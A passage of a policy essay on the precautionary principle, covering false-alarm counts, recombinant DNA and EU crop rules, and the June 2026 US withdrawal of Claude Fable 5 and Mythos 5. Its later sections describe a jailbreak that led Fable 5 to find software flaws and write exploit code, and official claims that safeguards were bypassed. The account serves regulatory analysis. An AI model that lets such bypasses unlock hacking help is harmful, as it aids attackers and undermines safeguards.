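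The second volume tried again. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. A case counted as a real one only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national ones, and at individual studies only if there were no reviews. This is how they sorted the 88:

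| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at one risk and ignored others from the same source | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a crop disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and the American swine flu programme of 1976. Only the alarm over food irradiation kept a useful product off the market for long. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies suggested harm, and did not approve irradiated foods again until the 1980s, by which time international reviews had found them safe.

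The most dramatic case was the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. In January, 12 soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and as far as scientists knew, every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because a rare nerve disease was occurring more often among the vaccinated. They had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

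One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This was in effect an if-then commitment, and it would have prevented most of the harm. The official in charge thought that distribution would take too long. That fear was reasonable, because in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began. Although the precaution proved unnecessary, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew at the time.

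### What four out of 88 means

Hansen and Tickner's count can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They started from a list of complaints about mistaken precautions, so they measured how many of those complaints were justified, not how many of all precautions were mistaken. The missed dangers came from a separate collection of cases chosen as examples of delay, so the two numbers can't be compared.

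Even the share of justified complaints is uncertain. Four of the 88 cases, or about 5%, were false alarms. If only the cases with clear verdicts count, four false alarms and 28 real risks, the share is one in eight. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in each of them, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28.

The standard of proof also favoured precaution, because a case counted as a false alarm only if there was strong evidence of safety, which is hard to get for almost anything. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Cox (2007) replied sharply in *Regulatory False Positives*. He welcomed the idea but objected that they had called highly uncertain risks "real" for poor reasons, such as the lack of a known safe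 dose, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption that they treated as fact. He argued that by such criteria even a nonexistent risk could count as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they set out their criteria so that others could try.

A more basic problem is that Hansen and Tickner counted a precaution as mistaken only if the risk did not exist. The action rule and Sunstein's examples concern real but small risks, where a rule can still do more harm than good. Critics have argued, for example, that fear of nuclear accidents left the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reject this as a false alarm because nuclear power has other problems, such as cost and waste. They may be right, but their answer doesn't show that the caution did more good than harm.

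The people who chose the cases mattered too. The agency acknowledged that most of its contributors had taken part in the histories they described. One had discovered the hole in the ozone layer, and another had spent most of his career campaigning to clean up the Great Lakes. They knew their subjects extremely well, but such a group was more likely to remember a warning officials had ignored than a product they had needlessly stopped.

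Products that were stopped are also hard to find. Hospitals count people with asbestos disease, but nobody counts the people who would have benefited from a product that never went on sale. Successful precautions are hard to count too, as the quiet months after the Mythos Preview warnings showed, so the missing evidence could include successes as well as mistakes. But the list of 88 has at least one surprising omission, the controls on recombinant DNA research, which are perhaps the clearest case of a precaution against a danger that did not appear.

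### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. He gave up the plan after a colleague telephoned in June 1971 to object that related work might put the virus's genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

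In July 1974, Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Nobody had been hurt, and no experiment had shown that anybody would be. The case for pausing was therefore much weaker than the case for acting on a modern cyber range result, but researchers worldwide observed the pause.

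About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. With very little data, they agreed to resume most of the work on two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises: researchers should plan containment into every experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines allowed low-risk experiments on an open bench, required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for riskier ones, and banned a few kinds. Many people thought the guidelines were too lax. Members of Congress drafted bills, opponents went to court, and some university towns threatened to ban the work. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of "Frankensteins" at Harvard and MIT, according to Time's *Shaping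 Life In the Lab*.

In 1977, specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on the weakened gut bacterium that most laboratories used for recombinant DNA experiments. They concluded that adding DNA could not turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the same kind of bacterium. In 1979 they reported that mice did not become infected when they ate the living bacteria or were injected with them. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from January 1979 and did so again in 1980. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. After millions of experiments, nobody had documented a hazard to public health.

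Several features of the system made it possible to loosen the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the guidelines included a procedure for amending them. The NIH therefore did not have to persuade Congress to repeal a law. The complete pause lasted only about seven months, and research under containment kept producing evidence afterward. Because the rules had levels, the NIH could move one kind of experiment down a level without declaring the whole field safe. The scientists who wanted looser rules were also able to do the experiments to test the risks.

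The precaution had drawbacks, though nobody seems to have measured them. Francis Black of Yale warned at a 1973 meeting that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg and Singer, who helped to organise the 1975 meeting, think the scientists' caution was worthwhile because it helped to prevent restrictive national legislation. But they are defending their own decision, and when an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he did not know, according to Distillations.

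An AI regulator would find parts of this hard to copy. The NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, but AI companies fund their own. Reassuring results from experiments on the weakened bacterium also remained valid because the bacterium stayed the same. AI regulators could loosen the rules for older models but would need to keep testing new ones.

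### Modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops came out of the same science, but the European rules on them developed very differently. From October 1998 until 2004, the EU approved no new modified crops. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that this had been an undue delay. In 2010 the European Commission summarized more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that modified plants were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Yet in 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and most of them did so in all or part of their territory.

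Berg and Singer complained about a similar inconsistency in 1995. Plants with a few precisely known genetic changes faced stricter rules than traditionally bred plants, which were likely to contain unknown changes.

Estimates of the harm from Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops vary with what they include. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading calculated in 2011 that European farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year because they could not grow existing modified varieties. This is well under 1% of the value of EU farm output, but it excludes crops that nobody developed because they could not be sold in Europe. Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that growing modified crops in the EU could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 7.5% of European farming's emissions. Most of that reduction depends on the assumption that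 higher European yields would prevent forest clearance elsewhere, which is plausible but hard to check.

Defenders of the restrictions on genetically modified crops argue that the evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms among their undecided cases. According to another passage from the 2013 volume, quoted by The Nature Institute, weak standards for assessing these crops could lead to a repeat of the errors made with asbestos. Nobody has shown comparable harm from eating the crops. The farming record is more mixed, since heavy use of one weedkiller on crops modified to survive it has produced weeds that survive it too.

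The other reply is about consent. People may refuse a food for reasons unrelated to toxicology, such as dislike of corporate control over seeds, and farmers who want to stay free of modified crops need protection from their neighbours' pollen. Most of the early benefits went to farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a tiny risk. This is a reasonable argument for labels and minimum distances between fields, but a weaker one for a ban, which takes the choice away from people who would like the product.

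Consent may matter more for AI than for genetically modified food, because shoppers can avoid modified maize but people cannot choose to avoid the harm from a cyberattack. But if a government restricts a model because the public does not want it, it should give that as the reason. Test results cannot lift a restriction based on public opposition, so developers should not have to keep running tests in the hope that they will.

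### Who has to look again

The EU had a procedure for revisiting its rules, as the Americans did for their guidelines, but new evidence could be submitted at any time without forcing anyone to decide. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize for cultivation, and the EU's food safety authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005. The application then stalled until 2013, when the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member governments opposed the maize, which was too few under the voting rules to reject it, but the Commission still did not approve it.

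The cases therefore seem to differ in whether somebody has to review the rule, whether the reviewer can change it, and whether anyone is producing the evidence a review would need. The NIH guidelines met the last two conditions, and impatient scientists supplied much of the pressure for review. The swine flu programme met all three and stopped within a year. The decision to allow leaded petrol met none of them after 1926, which suggests that permissions need review as much as restrictions do.

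These cases are far too few to prove the point, and some fit it badly. The EU reviewed its ban on virginiamycin and kept it, and the proposal to ban saccharin remained pending for 14 years despite repeated attention from Congress. Revision clauses may also be most common where the politics are already calm, in which case the calm could explain the good results.

AI rules offer a chance to test properly how often precaution is mistaken, because governments are writing many of them at once and the evidence changes within months. The test would require a public record of every restriction from the day it began, to avoid relying on complaints collected decades later. Each entry would give the evidence for the rule, the finding that would justify loosening or tightening it, and who must decide and by when. It would also list the models and uses that the rule delayed and who had asked for them,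 since those losses would otherwise go unrecorded. People from both sides would agree beforehand on what counts as a false alarm, including a rule that reduced a real risk but whose drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

After a few years, researchers could measure how long each rule took to change after the specified finding was made. They could compare rules that must be reviewed, such as California's definitions, with rules that have no such requirement. If the lesson from recombinant DNA is right, the rules with required reviews should change sooner, and should loosen or tighten depending on the findings. If they loosen after reassuring findings but never tighten after worrying ones, the reviews are probably serving the industry more than the public. If they change no faster than the other rules, review clauses matter less than this history suggests, and legislators would do better to give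 restrictions a fixed expiry date.

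## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, because researchers had found a way round the safeguards on one of them. The government lifted the restriction 18 days later. No law had been written for ordering such a withdrawal. Officials published very little, so most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in how the case is seen, and from people who spoke anonymously.

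### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer that joined the framework would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with the government. Under another clause, nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing.

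Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or specifies when a covered model may be released to the general public. The order also attaches no consequence to a bad test result, so it contains the testing part of an if-then commitment but not the response that a bad result would trigger.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The American government and the British institute had examined Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that American officials had raised no objection.

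On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) adds that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to an administration request for feedback. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials held three calls with Dario Amodei. They wanted him to take the model down, and he asked for more time and information.

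The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July with an extra filter.

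### What the jailbreak showed

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks. If almost every safeguarded model has some narrow jailbreak, a regulator who finds one learns little about whether the model is dangerous without knowing what the jailbreak lets a user do.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same work on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and all eight it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the shutdown, described the flaws Anthropic had seen as minor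 and already known.

This is a good argument about marginal risk, but it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the code contains only simple flaws, a strong model and a weak one will both find them, so the comparison won't reveal any difference between the models. A better test would use the jailbreak on code whose flaws Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found those flaws too, its safeguards would have failed where they mattered most. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but its post doesn't describe a test like this.

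Officials described a much more serious danger than Anthropic did. They said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Neither Amazon nor the government released the findings, so outsiders cannot tell which description is right.

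Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic summarized their opinion accurately, it would count heavily against the shutdown, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order. There was therefore no official report to compare with Anthropic's account.

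### Would Anthropic not fix it?

The government's second complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". People close to Anthropic denied that officials had begged or that the company had refused. They said the government had only demanded that Anthropic take the model down within 90 minutes, without giving details of the threat.

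Both sides say Amodei disputed how serious the jailbreak was and did not agree to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, he was on the phone by about a quarter past one, roughly four hours before the letter arrived, which was hardly enough time for anyone to repeat the tests.

A third claim came from a single unnamed source, and no evidence for it is public. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Albergotti could not say which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

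Officials also seem to have wanted time to strengthen the government's own security. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until that was done, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

It matters which of these was the real reason, because each implies a different condition for lifting the order:

- If the problem was the jailbreak, Anthropic had to block it.
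- If a Chinese group had access to Mythos, Anthropic had to find that access and close it. A better filter on Fable 5 would not have helped.
- If the government needed time to repair its own systems, Anthropic could only wait.

The outcome fits the first reason best. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, and the controls ended. However, Lutnick attributed their withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

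Officials still had fair reasons to move quickly. Anthropic had said that a model with these abilities could do great damage in the wrong hands. The report came from one of Anthropic's investors, which probably had little to gain from a false alarm. A jailbreak can spread online in days, whereas Anthropic could switch its service back on if the danger turned out to be small. A pause of a few days can therefore be justified even if the danger is improbable. This reasoning supports the pause over the first weekend much better than over the two weeks that followed, when officials had time to write down what they had found.

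### An export rule used as a recall power

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to chip companies to control sales to particular customers in China. This letter was broader than earlier ones.

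The law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found the legal reasoning novel in three ways:

1. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights.
2. It treated remote use of the model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it the power to regulate such access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already.
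3. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner in the world.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority. Because the controls ended so soon, the courts may never decide the question.

The government also issued the order with little formal review. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, said that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government assesses risks itself. When asked whether the bureau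 had done a risk assessment, he pointed to CAISI.

Officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House were on the calls, and the NSA had looked at the evidence. A formal review would mainly have added a record of who agreed to what, and why. It might also have assigned someone to ask whether weaker models could do the same thing.

#### Suspicion of a political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already in a legal fight. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled on 27 August that the label was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Sacks, who had long accused Anthropic of fearmongering to win favourable regulation, said the earlier disputes had nothing to do with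 the export controls.

The ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it concerned a different decision by a different department. The suspicion also fits poorly with the government's decisions to let the release go ahead on 9 June and to restrict a model from Anthropic's main rival two weeks after the shutdown. The motive remains unproven, and secrecy hurt the government here too. If officials had good evidence of a dangerous jailbreak, they could have answered the charge most easily by publishing at least a summary of it.

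The shutdown also damaged trust abroad. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might conclude they should not rely on American AI, and Fortune (2026) reported a similar reaction among politicians in Europe.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 companies, at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

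No published test result required this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version had found flaws in two web browsers and some components of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. That left it below the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. The government was evidently applying a different standard, which it did not state. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

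The limited release was still a much lighter measure than the order against Anthropic. Nobody lost a service they were already using, and the government approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. OpenAI also used the time to check whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work.

Analysts with very different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system involuntary and complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew its requirements. Lee (2026) reached the same view three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) disliked formal approval of the kind drugs need but thought the new system was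 worse because it offered no public reasons and no way to appeal. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), but two people told CNBC that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. Kessler's testimony to the House supports the analysts' view. When asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

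The analysts were right about June and July 2026 if a licence is permission that a company needs before it can safely sell its product. But two models in one month are not many, and the public cannot easily tell what has happened since because the framework is secret. In early August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not describe it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only companies taking part would receive the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework's publication. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies, since officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. In November the administration was still refusing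 to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

Some secrecy is sensible because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to avoid triggering them, and detailed hacking tests might help attackers. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a threshold that lets developers know whether they face a review. Officials could also publish the consequences of a bad result without revealing how they test.

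### What the critics asked for

Anthropic said on 12 June that governments should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute and through a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. Londoño and the Center for American Progress wanted much the same safeguards. The June order included almost none of them.

| What critics or Anthropic wanted | What happened in June |
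| --- | --- |
| Published criteria | The government gave no public standard for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown |
| Written findings | The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
| A measure that fits the finding | The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5 |
| A right of appeal | Anthropic negotiated in private, and a customer went to court |
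| An end date | The letter's effects lasted until officials chose to withdraw it |

Finding a way around Fable 5's filters revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Including Mythos 5 in the order took a tool away from people who were repairing important software. Its inclusion makes sense only if officials had another reason, such as the suspected Chinese access.

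A narrower measure was probably available for Fable 5 too. When its filters block a request, the system passes it to an older model. The government could have asked Anthropic to send nearly all security work to that older model until a new filter was ready, which would have left Fable 5 available for everything else. Officials might reply that they could not trust filters that someone had just bypassed.

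Two days earlier, the same administration had handled software flaws better, with a CISA directive that had public criteria and deadlines that change with the facts. But CISA had years of records to work from, and nobody has such records for jailbreaks.

Anthropic has proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right.

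The scale's baseline includes other AI models, so a jailbreak could score low simply because last year's model was also dangerous. California's SB 53 rules out that excuse. The companies drafting the scale are well placed to describe a jailbreak's severity, but they sell AI models or access to them, so a government should decide how severe a jailbreak must be to require a shutdown.

### A poor procedure is weak evidence against testing

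People who distrust government power over AI can fairly cite this case. Officials used a law meant for something else, gave no public reasons, and didn't tell the company, with which they had been quarrelling, what would satisfy them. Anyone who proposes giving officials wide discretion has to explain why they would use it better than they did here.

But most of these faults came from the procedure. The government could have published a summary of the evidence, compared Fable 5 with weaker models and set a date for review, and still acted on a test without waiting for an attack.

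The case supports giving government the power to act after a model's release. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon reported a bypass within two days of launch. Whether that bypass was serious or trivial, more people will test a model after its release than before. The case also shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly and later restored, which would not have been true if Anthropic had published the weights.

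The episode supports one argument made by critics of test results, that a demonstration without a baseline is poor grounds for a severe measure. Anthropic argued that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Such a standard would repeat the mistake of the Delaney Clause on food additives.

Nobody can say whether the shutdown prevented any harm. No attack using the jailbreak is on public record, but the model was available for only three days before the order, and the technique was largely blocked when the model returned.

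### Proposals for a proper process

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were already working on an alternative in Congress, and released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the bill would require public reporting from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, require independent verification and protect whistleblowers. It would also override, for three years, state laws on the safety of advanced models.

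Obernolte followed it in July with a US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would cut the deadline for reporting incidents from the earlier draft's 15 days to 72 hours and create a public register of large developers. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit, which is a useful check because the developers would be the auditors' main customers. The Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, would keep the power to stop a model but would have to meet a statutory test to use it.

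Anthropic's October draft bill also includes 72-hour alerts but lets a federal judge decide whether to pause a model. A court would normally supply much of what was missing in June, including a stated standard, a decision with reasons and a right of appeal. The bill sets a high standard, under which the risk must be both near-term and very large. The evidence Anthropic described in June, a few simple flaws that weaker models could also find, would almost certainly not have met that standard, though evidence that anyone could unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5 might have. Anthropic would therefore probably have won its own case under the rule it proposed, if its account of the facts was accurate.

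Getting a court order also takes longer than sending a letter, which matters if a serious jailbreak is already spreading. The Center for American Progress suggests a compromise in which officials could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose what they had done and defend it in court. Congress could also overrule them. If such a restriction expired after a few days unless a judge extended it, officials could have acted on 12 June much as they did, but they would have had to produce their evidence the following week or let the restriction lapse.

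Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, so the Commerce Department could still handle the next case in the same way.
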